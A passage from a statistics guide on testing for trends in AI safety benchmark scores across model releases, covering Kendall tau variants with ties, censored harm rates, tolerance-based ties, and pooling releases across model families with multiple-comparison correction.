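Tau-a, the version in the previous section, keeps tied pairs in the denominator, so it cannot be larger than 1 − T/N, as the linguistics paper *Swap distance minimization in SOV languages. Cognitive and mathematical foundations* (2023) proves. Tau-b partly adjusts for ties, but it still cannot reach 1 when only one of the two variables has ties (*Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions*, 2022), which is the usual situation in a release series. The 2022 paper also describes a version that divides S by only the N − T untied pairs. This version can reach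 1 and corresponds to treating ties as missing.

The versions of the test disagree most on a saturated benchmark, where most models score at or near the maximum. Suppose eight releases score 90, 97 and then 100 percent six times in a row. Of the 28 pairs of releases, the score rises in 13 and is tied in 15. In the last column, twelve more releases score 100 percent.

| Measure | 8 releases | 20 releases |
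|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Tau-b | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| S divided by untied pairs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exact two-sided p-value | 0.036 | 0.005 |
| Theil-Sen slope | 0 | 0 |

A reader might conclude from tau-a alone that the trend is weak and getting weaker, or from the untied pairs alone that every release improved on the last. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, warns that ignoring ties can overstate an association. The p-value falls as perfect scores accumulate, because it becomes less likely that the two lowest scores would come first by chance. But scores have not risen since the third release, and the Theil-Sen slope is zero because more than half of the pairwise slopes are zero.

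Tau-a declines because each new perfect score adds two rising pairs but more ties than the one before. *Degree-degree dependencies in directed networks with heavy-tailed degrees* (2013) describes the same problem in large networks, where ties can push tau towards zero even if the variables are related.

Corsi and Urbano explain that tau-a is meant for comparing a ranking with a known reference order, while tau-b is meant for measuring the agreement between two rankings when neither is the reference. Tau-a is the average tau over all ways of breaking the ties at random. Release order is a known reference, so tau-a suits a release series, preferably reported with the number of tied pairs. Tau-b is better for checking whether two safety benchmarks rank the same models alike.

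When every release has the same score, S and its variance are both zero. Tau-a is then zero, but tau-b is undefined because its denominator is zero, so software returns no value. These missing values can distort an average over many benchmarks. *Ties Matter* (2023), a study of automatic metrics for machine translation, created ties by sorting one metric's scores into equal-width bins. The metric's average correlation with human ratings could rise by a large margin, but the correlation was defined for fewer groups of translations, so the averages no longer covered the same data. An analyst who averages tau-b over 17 safety benchmarks would lose every benchmark on which all the models had perfect scores. Those benchmarks have the least evidence of any trend, so the average would be too high if scores on the others were mostly rising.

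The same study found that the usual versions of tau give no credit for correctly predicted ties. In its example, one metric ordered 14 of 15 pairs correctly, counting ties, and another ordered nine correctly, but these versions rated the first metric about equal to or worse than the second.

### Scores reported only as limits

Environmental scientists have long dealt with measurements such as "less than 1 microgram per litre", which statisticians call censored values. These are very common. McNair and colleagues report that 52 percent of 3,205 measurements of *E. coli* at Michigan beaches, all made by one genetic method, were below the reporting limit.

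Analysts often replace values known only to be below a limit with zero, half the limit or the limit itself. Helsel and Hirsch call this "not defensible" and demonstrate the problem with two groups of artificial data. A t-test on the complete data found a difference between the groups, with a p-value of 0.04. They then hid every value below 1, which affected 14 of 20 values in one group and 5 of 22 in the other. Replacing the hidden values with 0 gave a p-value of 0.01, while replacing them with 1 gave 0.19, so the conclusion depended on an arbitrary choice. A rank test, which needed no replacement values, gave similar p-values before and after the values were hidden (0.003 and 0.002). Helsel and Hirsch consider deleting the hidden values even worse than replacing them.

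Like other rank tests, Mann-Kendall can handle censored values, such as those recorded only as below a limit, because it uses only ranks. If there is only one limit, all values below it tie with each other and rank below every measured value above it. Hirsch and Slack (1984), in *A nonparametric trend test for seasonal data with serial dependence*, describe a related trend test as robust to censoring for the same reason. In New Zealand's official guidance on environmental trends, Snelder, Fraser and colleagues (2021) recommend Mann-Kendall for data that often include censored values.

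Suppose a developer reports harm rates of 3 percent, 2 percent and then "under 1 percent" for each of the next three releases. Of the ten pairs of releases, seven show a fall and three are tied, so S is −7 and the exact p-value is 0.10. The result could be very different if the developer reported the last three rates exactly. If they were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 percent, S would be −10 and the p-value 0.017. If those three rates came in the reverse order, S would be −4 and the p-value 0.48.

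The speed of the decline is also uncertain. Helsel and Hirsch suggest calculating the Theil-Sen slope twice, replacing the values below the limit first with zero and then with the limit itself. Here that gives a decline of about 0.9 or 0.5 points per release. But they recommend this method only if fewer than 20 percent of the values are below the limit, and in a series of five releases a single such value makes up 20 percent.

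Several different limits in one series are harder to handle, because "under 5" could be more or less than 3. Helsel and Hirsch apply the highest limit to the whole series, which turns <1, <1, 3, <5, 7 into <5, <5, <5, <5, 7 and lowers the largest possible S to 4. PNNL scores only comparisons whose direction is unknown as zero, which keeps more information and gives an S of 6.

The PNNL method can produce a false trend if the limits change over time. Suppose a developer's limit for reporting harm rates drops from 3 to 1 percent between two releases. A fall from 4 to 2 percent between them counts as a fall, but a rise from 0.5 to 2 percent counts as zero because the developer reported the earlier rate only as "under 3 percent". Falls are therefore more likely to count than rises. Applying the 3 percent limit to every release removes this bias but discards some of the newer, more precise results.

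Treating the limits as scores is even more misleading. Suppose five releases produce no harmful answers on tests of 100, 150, 300, 500 and 1,000 prompts. By the 3/n rule, the developer can report harm rates below 3, 2, 1, 0.6 and 0.3 percent. These limits fall at every step, which gives a p-value of 0.017, but they fall only because the tests grew. The observed rates are all tied at zero, so the correct S is zero.

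"Under 1 percent" is ambiguous too. It may describe an observed rate, such as four harmful answers in 500, or an upper confidence limit, such as the one for no harmful answers in 300. Chemists withhold low readings because their instruments are unreliable in that range, but evaluators have no such reason to withhold a count. Four harmful answers in 500 is an imprecise result, but anyone can calculate its error, and if evaluators publish both numbers, analysts don't have to substitute or recode any values.

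## What changes when differences too small to measure are counted as ties?

Counting small differences as ties can remove a significant trend or create one. In the invented series, a tolerance of 3 points raises the p-value from 0.017 to 0.13, because the test no longer counts the 2-point gains between neighbouring releases. For six releases scoring 60, 59.5, 68, 67.5, 75 and 74.5 percent, a tolerance of 1 point lowers the p-value from 0.14 to 0.022, because the test no longer counts the three half-point drops.

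With a tolerance, the test takes some account of the size of differences, which the ordinary test does not. If a series rises from 70.0 to 70.4 percent in steps of 0.1, a tolerance of half a point makes all ten pairs ties and S zero, so the series no longer gets the same p-value as the invented series.

### The extended test

Nikolakopoulos and colleagues developed their extended Mann-Kendall test for annual figures on blood donation in Europe, which were unreliable in the first years of data collection. The analyst chooses a tolerance d and calculates:

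S = Σ sgn(xⱼ − xᵢ), summed over all pairs in which release j came after release i and the scores differ by more than d

Pairs that differ by d or less add nothing. The variance of S also has to change. For each release i, let uᵢ be the number of scores more than d below its own score, and vᵢ the number more than d above it. Then:

Var(S) = [ Σ(uᵢ − vᵢ)² + Σuᵢ ] / 3

For the invented series with a tolerance of 3 points, the calculation is:

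| Release | Score | u | v | (u − v)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 72 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 74 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 76 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| E | 78 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | | 6 | 6 | 26 |

The variance is (26 + 6)/3, or 10.7, compared with 16.7 when d is zero. With d at zero, the formula matches the ordinary one, including the correction for exact ties. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues derive the formula as an estimate of the variance for data from an unknown distribution. For any given set of scores, it also gives the exact variance of S across all possible orderings.

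### Ties that do not form groups

The ordinary tie correction requires groups of releases that all share a score. A tolerance doesn't produce such groups, because its ties are not transitive. With d at 3 points, release A (70 percent) ties with B (72), and B ties with C (74), but A and C differ by 4 points and do not tie. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues give an example with blood-pressure readings of 94.9, 95.2 and 95.8. With a tolerance of 0.6, the middle reading ties with both of the others, which do not tie with each other.

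A tie here means that two scores are too close to separate, not that they are equal, so two small differences can each count as a tie and still add up to a large one. *Ties Matter* points out the same property in pairwise significance tests, where A may not differ significantly from B, nor B from C, even though A and C do differ.

An analyst who forces the releases in the invented series into tie groups gets the wrong variance. If a chain of ties counts as one group, that group contains all five releases and the corrected variance is zero, although S is 6. If the analyst pairs A with B and C with D and leaves E alone, the variance is 14.7 and the normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.19 instead of 0.13.

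Some software does build chains. In IMSL, a library of numerical routines, the tie-counting function has a setting called FUZZ. The function puts two observations in the same group if every gap between successive values from one to the other is smaller than FUZZ. According to the documentation, evenly spaced values can therefore all end up in one group.

Sorting scores into bins of equal width produces proper groups, but the result depends on where the bins start. If the bins are 3 points wide and the first starts at 70, A and B share a bin, as do D and E, and the p-value is 0.067. If the first starts at 69, only B and C share a bin, and the p-value is 0.033. The extended test avoids this arbitrary choice because it uses only the differences between scores.

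### When a tolerance hides a trend

The table applies three tolerances to the invented series. A tolerance of 3 points roughly equals the resolution calculated earlier for the best-measured comparison, and 5.5 points is just under the resolution for two independent scores.

| Tolerance | Pairs that count | S | Variance of S | Exact p-value | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10 | 10 | 16.7 | 0.017 | 0.027 |
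| 3 points | 6 | 6 | 10.7 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 5.5 points | 3 | 3 | 4.3 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Every pair that counts in each row is a rise, but the evidence weakens as the tolerance grows because more of the 120 possible orderings give the same S. With a tolerance of 3 points, an ordering has an S of 6 if every pair more than 3 points apart rises. Scores 2 points apart can swap places without changing S, as long as no score is swapped more than once. Eight orderings meet that condition and their eight mirror images have an S of −6, so the p-value is 16/120. With a tolerance of 5.5 points, 25 orderings in each direction qualify, so the p-value is 50/120.

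More releases can make up for this loss. The next table assumes that the series continues upward by exactly 2 points per release.

| Releases | No tolerance | 3 points | 5.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.036 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.0004 | 0.008 | 0.049 |

With seven releases, the trend is significant even with a tolerance of 5.5 points. At that tolerance, no release counts as better than either of the two before it, so the evidence comes entirely from pairs of releases at least three places apart.

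With exactly five releases, the p-value can be 0.05 or lower only if no counted pair goes against the trend and the tolerance ties at most one pair, or two pairs that share a release. Two ties that share a release give a p-value of exactly 0.05, while two separate ties give 0.067. To meet this requirement, the highest and lowest scores must be more than three tolerances apart. That means more than 9 points for a tolerance of 3 points, and more than 16.5 for a tolerance of 5.5. The invented series spans 8 points, which is too few for either tolerance.

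The tolerance d does not change the estimated speed of the trend, because the analyst still calculates the Theil-Sen slope from the original scores. The slope remains 2 points per release.

### When a tolerance reveals a trend

The series 60, 59.5, 68, 67.5, 75, 74.5 rises through three levels, with a half-point drop within each. Of its 15 pairs, 12 rise and three fall, so S is 9 and the exact p-value is 0.14. A tolerance of 1 point turns the three falls into ties, which raises S to 12, the highest value possible with three tied pairs, and lowers the p-value to 0.022. Here the ties do form groups, so the ordinary tie correction would give the same variance as the new formula.

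On a 500-prompt test, a half-point drop isn't good evidence of any real change, because the standard error of a difference at these refusal rates is about 3 points. The ordinary test still counts each such drop as evidence against the trend.

The same can happen with five releases. Scores of 70, 72, 71.5, 76 and 78 contain one fall and give a p-value of 0.083. A tolerance of 1 point turns the fall into a tie and lowers the p-value to 0.033. If a series of five had two such falls in separate places, counting both as ties would give a p-value of 0.067, which is still not significant.

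What happens in any particular series depends on which differences the tolerance removes:

- If most of them go in the direction of the trend, S moves towards zero and the p-value usually rises. This is typical of steady progress in small steps.
- If most of them go against the trend, S moves away from zero and the p-value falls. This is typical of large improvements separated by periods with little change.
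- If they go both ways about equally often, S stays about the same. The p-value usually still falls, because the variance of S shrinks as more pairs tie.

### How much power does a tolerance add?

Nikolakopoulos and colleagues checked whether a tolerance that removes random reversals makes the test much more powerful. They used the simulated series described earlier, in which the true value rises by one unit per measurement, and set the tolerance between zero and twice the noise (the standard deviation of a single measurement). The table gives the percentage of series in which the test found a trend at the two-sided 0.05 level.

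| Simulated series | d = 0 | 0.5 × noise | 1 × noise | 1.5 × noise | 2 × noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 measurements, normal noise of 10 units | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 61.9 | 55.3 |
| 30 measurements, normal noise of 20 units | 59.3 | 59.9 | 60.2 | 58.9 | 54.5 |
| 20 measurements, uniform noise of 10 units | 59.2 | 59.1 | 58.6 | 59.5 | 62.1 |
| 30 measurements, uniform noise of 20 units | 55.9 | 54.6 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 62.7 |
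| No trend, 20 measurements, normal noise | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| No trend, 20 measurements, uniform noise | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

With normal noise, the best tolerance adds about one percentage point of power. The gain was no larger in simulations where the trend accelerates over time. A tolerance of twice the noise lowers power by several points in the two normal examples in the table. The last two rows have no trend, so the false-alarm rate there should be 5 percent. With normal noise and the largest tolerance, it falls to 2.7 percent, which makes the test too conservative.

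Uniform noise behaves differently because it is bounded. Two measurements of the same true value can never differ by more than the width of the noise range, so any larger difference must reflect a real change. This makes large differences especially informative, and a tolerance that discards small ones can help. In the two uniform examples, a tolerance of twice the noise adds 3 and 7 points of power, while smaller tolerances add almost nothing or slightly reduce it.

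Nikolakopoulos and colleagues describe the gain in power as one of the test's main advantages. The results for normal noise are the ones that apply to safety scores, because an average over hundreds of answers has approximately normal errors. An evaluator should therefore not adopt a tolerance in the hope of detecting more trends.

### The theoretical optimum

Their mathematical analysis explains why the gain is so small. It considers a very long series with a slight straight-line trend, one so slight that detection remains uncertain however long the series is. The expected value of the test statistic, which is S divided by its standard deviation, is then:

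λ g(d) / √( 3(α₊ + α₋ − 2β) )

Here λ is the strength of the trend, and g(d) is the probability density at d of the difference between two noise values. The other terms are probabilities from comparing one noise value with two others. It is more than d above both with probability α₊, more than d below both with probability α₋, and more than d above the first but more than d below the second with probability β.

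A slight trend affects S only through pairs whose difference is close to the threshold d, where a small push can turn a tie into a rise or a fall into a tie. If the noise is normal, there are fewer such pairs as d grows, so the numerator, which represents the signal, shrinks. The denominator, which represents the random variation in S, also shrinks as more pairs tie. It shrinks slightly faster at first, so the ratio rises, peaking when d is about 1.34 times the standard error of a single score. That is about 0.95 times the standard error of a difference, which is √2 times as large.

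For noise with a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives 0.282λ with no tolerance and 0.288λ with the best tolerance, an increase of about 2 percent. The standard regression test, which is the best choice for a straight-line trend with normal noise, reaches 0.289λ. In long series, the ordinary Mann-Kendall test is already so close to that limit that adding a tolerance can improve it only slightly.

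In the invented series, the optimal threshold for a tie would be about 2.7 points, which is enough to tie all the neighbouring releases and raise the p-value to 0.13. But that optimum applies to long series, where hundreds of pairs remain even after half or more are discarded. Five releases have only ten pairs, and losing even two can make significance impossible.

### Why short series need a permutation test

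Nikolakopoulos and colleagues define an effective sample size to decide when the normal approximation is safe. It is the number of measurements multiplied by the share of pairs that are not tied. They simulated series without a trend, with 20, 30, 50 and 100 measurements, and found that the false-alarm rate stayed close to 5 percent when the effective sample size was at least 10. They recommend a permutation test for smaller effective sizes.

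The invented series has an effective size of 5 without a tolerance, 3 with a tolerance of 3 points and 1.5 with a tolerance of 5.5 points. Any series of fewer than ten releases fails the requirement even without ties. When there is no trend, a tolerance of one standard error of a difference counts about 68 percent of pairs as ties, so a series would need about 32 releases to meet the requirement. A tolerance of 1.96 standard errors counts 95 percent as ties, so a series would need about 200.

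A permutation test works with any number of releases. It uses the exact calculation described earlier and applies the chosen tolerance to every ordering of the scores. A computer can check all 40,320 orderings of eight releases almost instantly. For ten or more releases, a random sample of orderings is sufficient. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly and may calculate one 2-point step as slightly larger than another, which matters when a difference exactly equals d. The analyst can avoid this by working with refusal counts or by choosing a tolerance between two possible differences, such as 1.9 or 2.1 points.

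Standard software may not offer the exact calculation. R-universe's *Kendall Rank Correlation and Mann-Kendall Trend Test* describes an R package that calculates exact p-values only when there are no ties. Otherwise it uses the normal approximation, which is adequate, according to the documentation, unless the ties are very extensive or the data very short. Both exceptions apply when there are only a handful of releases and small differences count as ties.

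Permutation tests assume that every ordering of the scores is equally likely if there is no trend, and counting small differences as ties does not remove that assumption. *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend* (2024) reports simulations in which the classical Mann-Kendall test gave too many false positives when successive values were positively correlated.

### The blood-donation example

Nikolakopoulos and colleagues applied their test to the number of platelet units donated per 1,000 inhabitants in 19 European countries from 2001 to 2005. Each country had only five values, so they calculated S for each country and added the results. They tried several tolerances.

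| Tolerance (units per 1,000 inhabitants) | Total S | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 0.024 |
| 0.05 | 45 | 0.0105 |
| 0.2 | 41 | 0.0075 |
| 0.4 | 23 | 0.07 |
| 5% of each country's average | 49 | 0.0019 |
| 10% of each country's average | 41 | 0.0025 |

The p-value first falls and then rises as the fixed tolerance grows. At 0.2, the test discards as many rises as falls, so S is the same as with no tolerance. But the variance of S drops from 316 to 224, which makes the same value more unusual. At 0.4, the test discards many more rises than falls. France, for example, moved from 3.26 to 3.50 units with only one small drop. It contributes 8 to S with no tolerance and nothing at 0.4.

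A fixed tolerance is also proportionally larger in countries with lower averages. The average was 13.6 units in Greece and 1.39 in Bulgaria, so a difference of 0.4 is about 3 percent of the Greek average and 29 percent of the Bulgarian one. Tolerances proportional to each country's average were tried for this reason, and they gave the smallest p-values.

Nikolakopoulos and colleagues present these results as an illustration rather than a finding about blood donation. An analyst could have reported a p-value of 0.0019 or 0.07 from the same data and plausibly justified either choice of tolerance. They therefore advise users to establish the measurement error, or agree on what counts as a meaningful difference, before applying the test.

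### How large should the tolerance be?

An evaluator can base the tolerance on the noise or on the size of change that would matter. The table applies three rules to the invented series, where the standard error of a difference is about 2.8 points. The 1-point threshold in the last row is only an example.

| Rule | Tolerance | Pairs of equally safe models that still count as different | Exact p-value |
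|---|---|---|---|
| One standard error of a difference | 2.8 points | 32% | 0.13 |
| 1.96 standard errors of a difference | 5.6 points | 5% | 0.42 |
| Smallest change that matters | 1 point | 72% | 0.017 |

A tolerance of 1.96 standard errors, the resolution, is the easiest to defend to a sceptical reader, because the evaluator could establish nearly every difference that still counts from that pair of releases alone. But it discards the many small differences that a trend test could otherwise combine, so it suits a longer series or one with large steps. If five releases scored 50, 58, 66, 74 and 82 percent on 500 prompts, every pair would exceed its resolution and the p-value would still be 0.017.

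A tie threshold of one standard error is close to the theoretical optimum for long series. Even if all the models were equally safe, about a third of the pairs would differ by more than that, but this does not cause extra false alarms, because increases and decreases would be equally common among them. In a short series, the problem is again that ties leave fewer pairs to count.

Both tolerances shrink as measurement improves, so an evaluator who wants to use one should first reduce the noise. If the invented series keeps rising by 2 points with each release, cutting the resolution from 5.6 points to about 3 makes the trend significant with six releases instead of seven.

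The smallest change that matters depends on consequences, not on noise. Clinical researchers use such thresholds when they compare patients in pairs. *Composite endpoints, including patient reported outcomes, in rare diseases* gives the example of a skin condition in which one patient counts as doing better than another only if their blister counts differ by more than three. For a refusal rate, the evaluator might ask how many additional harmful answers would change a decision about releasing the model. If that threshold is 1 point and the noise is 3 points, many of the differences that count will still be due to chance. The test's p-value allows for this, but a significant result does not mean that every counted difference is real.

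Thresholds that are too high reduce statistical power in medical trials, as they do in release series. In *Generalized pairwise comparisons of prioritized outcomes are a powerful and patient-centric analysis*, Deltuvaite-Thomas, De Backer and colleagues (2023) simulated trials of a treatment for Sanfilippo syndrome, a rare degenerative disease in children. Each trial compared 23 treated children with 23 untreated ones, pair by pair, and counted any difference below a threshold as a tie. With high thresholds, most pairs were tied, and too few untied pairs remained for the trial to have much power.

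Their method also uses tied pairs. If two children are too similar on the most important outcome, such as language, they are compared on the next, such as daily living skills. Raising the threshold could therefore increase power when the first outcome was a weak measure of the treatment's effect, because more pairs were then compared on better measures. A safety evaluator could similarly compare two releases of an agent by their violation rates and, if those are tied, by the average severity of their misconduct. The evaluator would have to fix the order of the measures in advance, just like the tolerance.

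*Nb.tie* (Collaud Coen and Bigi, 2022) describes a function in mannkendall, a software package for environmental data, that takes the measurement resolution as an input and counts values closer together than that as ties. The package's user guide recommends a value similar to the instrument's resolution. For a safety score, the smallest possible step would be too small a tolerance, because on a 500-prompt test one refusal changes the score by 0.2 points, but the noise is about ten times larger.

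A single tolerance may not suit every score in a series. With 500 prompts per model, the usual formula gives a resolution of 2.9 points for harm rates of 8 and 4 percent, so the evaluator can tell them apart. For rates of 2 and 0.5 percent, the resolution is 1.4 points, just small enough to detect the 1.5-point difference. If the evaluator uses 2.9 points throughout, the fall from 2 to 0.5 percent counts as a tie, although it is a reduction of three quarters. *Ties Matter* acknowledges a related limitation, which is that its fixed tolerance assumes a given difference means the same everywhere on the scale. Tolerances based on relative differences gave similar results in that study of translation metrics, but harm rates close to zero are a harder case.

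### Why the tolerance must be fixed beforehand

An analyst who tries many tolerances and reports the one with the lowest p-value will get false alarms more often than the stated rate. Cancer researchers made this mistake with tumour markers, substances whose levels may predict survival. To divide patients into high and low groups, they tried every observed level as the dividing line and kept the one with the lowest p-value. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, puts the resulting false-alarm rate at about 40 percent instead of 5. Correcting for the search raised two published p-values from 0.0224 to 0.29 and from 0.0028 to 0.06.

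The inflation is probably smaller when searching over tolerances, because neighbouring values of d use mostly the same pairs, but it can still turn a borderline result into a significant one. An analyst who has searched can correct for this by repeating the search on every possible ordering of the scores and finding the fraction of orderings whose lowest p-value is no higher than the observed one. For the series 60, 59.5, 68, 67.5, 75, 74.5, the lowest p-value at any tolerance is 0.022. Twenty of the 720 orderings reach a p-value that low or lower at some tolerance, so the corrected p-value is 0.028.

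The evaluator can fix the tolerance beforehand by committing to a rule, such as one standard error of a difference, and calculating the number after the measurements are complete. The permutation test remains valid if the rule would give the same tolerance whatever order the scores came in. Choosing a tolerance because it removes an inconvenient drop in the latest release violates that condition.

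A tolerance that worked on one benchmark is also unreliable on the next. *Ties Matter* chose tolerances that made automatic translation metrics agree best with human ratings, then applied them to ratings from a different year. For English to German, the agreement changed by only about 2 percent. For Chinese to English, the tolerance from one year did not suit the other, possibly because 23 percent of the human ratings were tied in the first year and 41 percent in the second. An evaluator cannot copy this method for a release series, because there are no independent ratings that show which differences are real.

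### Plotting the p-value against the tolerance

The analyst should base the verdict on one tolerance, d, but a plot of the p-value against d lets readers see how much the result depends on that choice. The plotted line has steps because the p-value can change only when d reaches one of the differences between scores. The table lists the first steps for the two main examples.

| Invented series: tolerance | Exact p-value | Six-release series: tolerance | Exact p-value |
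|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 points | 0.017 | Below 0.5 points | 0.14 |
| 2 to just under 4 | 0.13 | 0.5 to just under 6.5 | 0.022 |
| 4 to just under 6 | 0.42 | 6.5 to just under 7 | 0.028 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 7 to just under 7.5 | 0.067 |

For the invented series, the p-value starts low and rises once the tolerance reaches the size of a single step. The trend is significant only if 2-point differences count, so a reader who considers them too small to trust has no reason to accept the result. In a longer series with the same steady rise, the p-value would stay below 0.05 at higher tolerances.

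For the six-release series, the line falls below 0.05 almost immediately and stays there until the tolerance reaches 7 points. That range includes one standard error of a difference on a 500-prompt test (about 3 points) and the resolution (about 6), so all three rules for choosing d give the same result, provided the smallest change that matters is between half a point and 7 points. If the line dipped below 0.05 only over a narrow range, the result would depend on the exact tolerance, and the analyst would need to have recorded in advance a strong reason for choosing a value in that range.

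## Can pooling model families and benchmarks make up for short series?

Three releases from one developer can never show a significant trend, because even scores that rise with every release give a p-value of 0.33. If an analyst calculates S within each family (one developer's line of successive models) and adds the results, three releases from each of four developers can give a p-value as low as 0.0015. A significant pooled result shows that scores tend to move in one direction across the families, but it doesn't show that any particular family improved.

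### Adding S across families

Hirsch and colleagues used the seasonal Kendall test on river records. They calculated S separately for each calendar month and added the twelve values. If the months are independent, their variances add too. For phosphorus in the Klamath River, the total was −62 with a variance of 514, or 2.69 standard deviations from zero after the continuity correction.

Helsel and Frans (2006), in *Regional Kendall test for trend*, used monitoring sites in place of months. Their test calculates S for each site and adds the values to see whether the region as a whole is changing. The blood-donation example from Nikolakopoulos and colleagues was a regional test with 19 countries as the sites.

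For safety scores, model families take the place of sites. The test compares each model only with others in its own family, so it doesn't matter if one developer's models score around 90 percent and another's around 60. Families can also have different numbers of releases. To calculate the exact p-value, the analyst combines every possible ordering of the scores in one family with every ordering in the others. Three releases have six orderings, so four families of three releases have 6 × 6 × 6 × 6, or 1,296, combinations.

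The table shows what different pools can detect. The last column assumes that every family's true score improves by the same amount with each release, and that this amount equals the standard error of one score, as in the invented series.

| Pool | Smallest two-sided p-value | S needed for p ≤ 0.05 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 family of 5 releases | 0.017 | 10 out of 10 | 25% |
| 6 families of 2 | 0.031 | 6 out of 6 | 19% |
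| 12 families of 2 | 0.0005 | 8 out of 12 | 42% |
| 4 families of 3 | 0.0015 | 10 out of 12 | 32% |
| 6 families of 3 | 0.00004 | 12 out of 18 | 57% |
| 8 families of 3 | 0.000001 | 12 out of 24 | 85% |

Pooling eight families of three releases detects a trend about as well as testing a single family of seven. It takes 24 models instead of seven because pooling compares releases only within each family. But the industry can produce eight such families much sooner than one developer can produce seven comparable releases.

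With two releases per family, the pooled test just counts how many families' scores rose and how many fell. Across Li and colleagues' nine pairs of agents, the violation rate fell in five and rose in four, which gives a p-value of 1. Mean severity fell in seven, which gives a p-value of 0.18.

### Four open model lines

The twelve-checkpoint audit mentioned earlier is well suited to pooling. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on 200 fixed questions from each of five benchmarks. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs cover social bias and stereotypes, ToxiGen covers toxic statements, and XSTest covers the distinction between harmless and harmful requests. Each model answered every question under three prompt templates, and its score is the average of the three.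 Four of the five benchmarks were modified, so the scores are not comparable with those published elsewhere.

From one generation to the next, scores changed by an average of 8.00 points, up or down. To estimate how much of that change could be noise, Fan and colleagues simulated the audit 5,000 times, giving all three generations of a line the same success rate on each benchmark and template. The simulated changes averaged 2.22 points, and the average exceeded 3.30 in only one simulation in a thousand.

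The simulation treats the three templates as independent, although a model that gets a question wrong under one template will often get it wrong under the others. In the worst case, three templates would provide no more information than one, and the expected change from noise would rise to about 3.8 points, still less than half the change Fan and colleagues observed. The simulation also overstates the noise because it doesn't account for all the models answering the same questions. Fan and colleagues kept only total counts, so nobody can calculate the paired errors from their data.

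So these models changed between generations by much more than the noise. But 47.5 percent of the steps were downward, close to the half expected if scores moved at random. Fan and colleagues conclude that a score for one release should not be carried over to the next, and make no claim about a trend.

### The pooled test on BBQ

Fan and colleagues' table of scores has enough data for a regional Kendall test. They did not run one, so the results below are not theirs. BBQ comes closest to showing a trend.

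| Line | BBQ scores, in order | S, no tolerance | S, 5 points | S, 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 40.8, 56.3, 63.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen | 40.7, 65.0, 43.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 49.7, 56.2, 61.3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemma | 31.7, 30.3, 65.0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Orderings at least as extreme, of 1,296 | | 82 | 56 | 96 |
| Exact two-sided p-value | | 0.063 | 0.043 | 0.074 |

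With no tolerance, ten of the twelve comparisons rise and two fall. Three scores can be ordered in six ways, of which one has no falls, two have one, two have two and one has three. Across four lines, no falls can occur in one way and exactly one fall in 4 × 2 = 8 ways. Two falls can occur within one line in 4 × 2 = 8 ways, or in two different lines in 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways. This gives 41 orderings with two falls or fewer, and including their mirror images, which have two rises or fewer, doubles the total to 82.

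On BBQ, a tolerance of 5 points turns Gemma's 1.4-point drop and Qwen's 2.3-point rise into ties. The drop counted against the trend and the rise counted for it, so S stays at 8. But with only ten comparisons left, fewer orderings reach 8, and the p-value drops to 0.043. A tolerance of 6 points also removes Mistral's 5.1-point rise, from 56.2 to 61.3, and the p-value increases to 0.074. Whether the trend is significant at these two tolerances therefore depends on Mistral's rise alone.

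The noise estimate does not determine which tolerance is right. An average change of 2.22 points from noise alone corresponds to a standard error of about 2.8 points per step, the same as in the invented series. A tolerance of one standard error gives the significant result, while a tolerance of 1.96 standard errors, about 5.5 points, gives the nonsignificant one. Both rules are defensible, and the noise estimate is uncertain. The lowest p-value at any tolerance is 0.025, for tolerances from 1.4 to just under 2.3 points.

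The release dates weaken the result further. Fan and colleagues list a gap of zero months between the last two Yi models, the 6-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Yi-1.5. If the two models count as simultaneous, the 7.2-point difference between them is an effect of size and adds nothing to S. The p-value is then 0.10 with no tolerance and 0.074 with a tolerance of 5 points.

### Correcting for five benchmarks

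BBQ is also the most favourable of five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Yi | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma | Total S | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 0.063 |
| ToxiGen | 3 | −3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.44 |
| XSTest | 3 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CrowS-Pairs | −3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| TruthfulQA | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −4 | 0.44 |

Five independent tests, each with a threshold of 0.05, have a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction, also used for the nine pairs of agents, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the risk at or below 5 percent even if the tests are related. For five benchmarks the threshold is 0.01, and BBQ's p-value is above that at every tolerance. With four lines of three releases and no tolerance, only the maximum S of 12 would pass, because an S of 10 has a p-value of 0.014.

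Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as the Bonferroni correction and rejects at least as often. The analyst compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Here the smallest p-value exceeds 0.05/5, so Holm's method rejects none of the five null hypotheses.

Correction is unnecessary if the analyst names one main result in advance. Fan and colleagues named the average size of the changes and describe everything else as exploratory. For a question about direction, the main result could be S summed across all benchmarks and lines. In their data, 34 comparisons rise and 26 fall, so S is 8 and the p-value is 0.47. An analyst who reported only BBQ's p-value of 0.043 would be presenting the most favourable fifth of the audit and omitting that the whole shows no overall direction.

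### Benchmarks that share the same models

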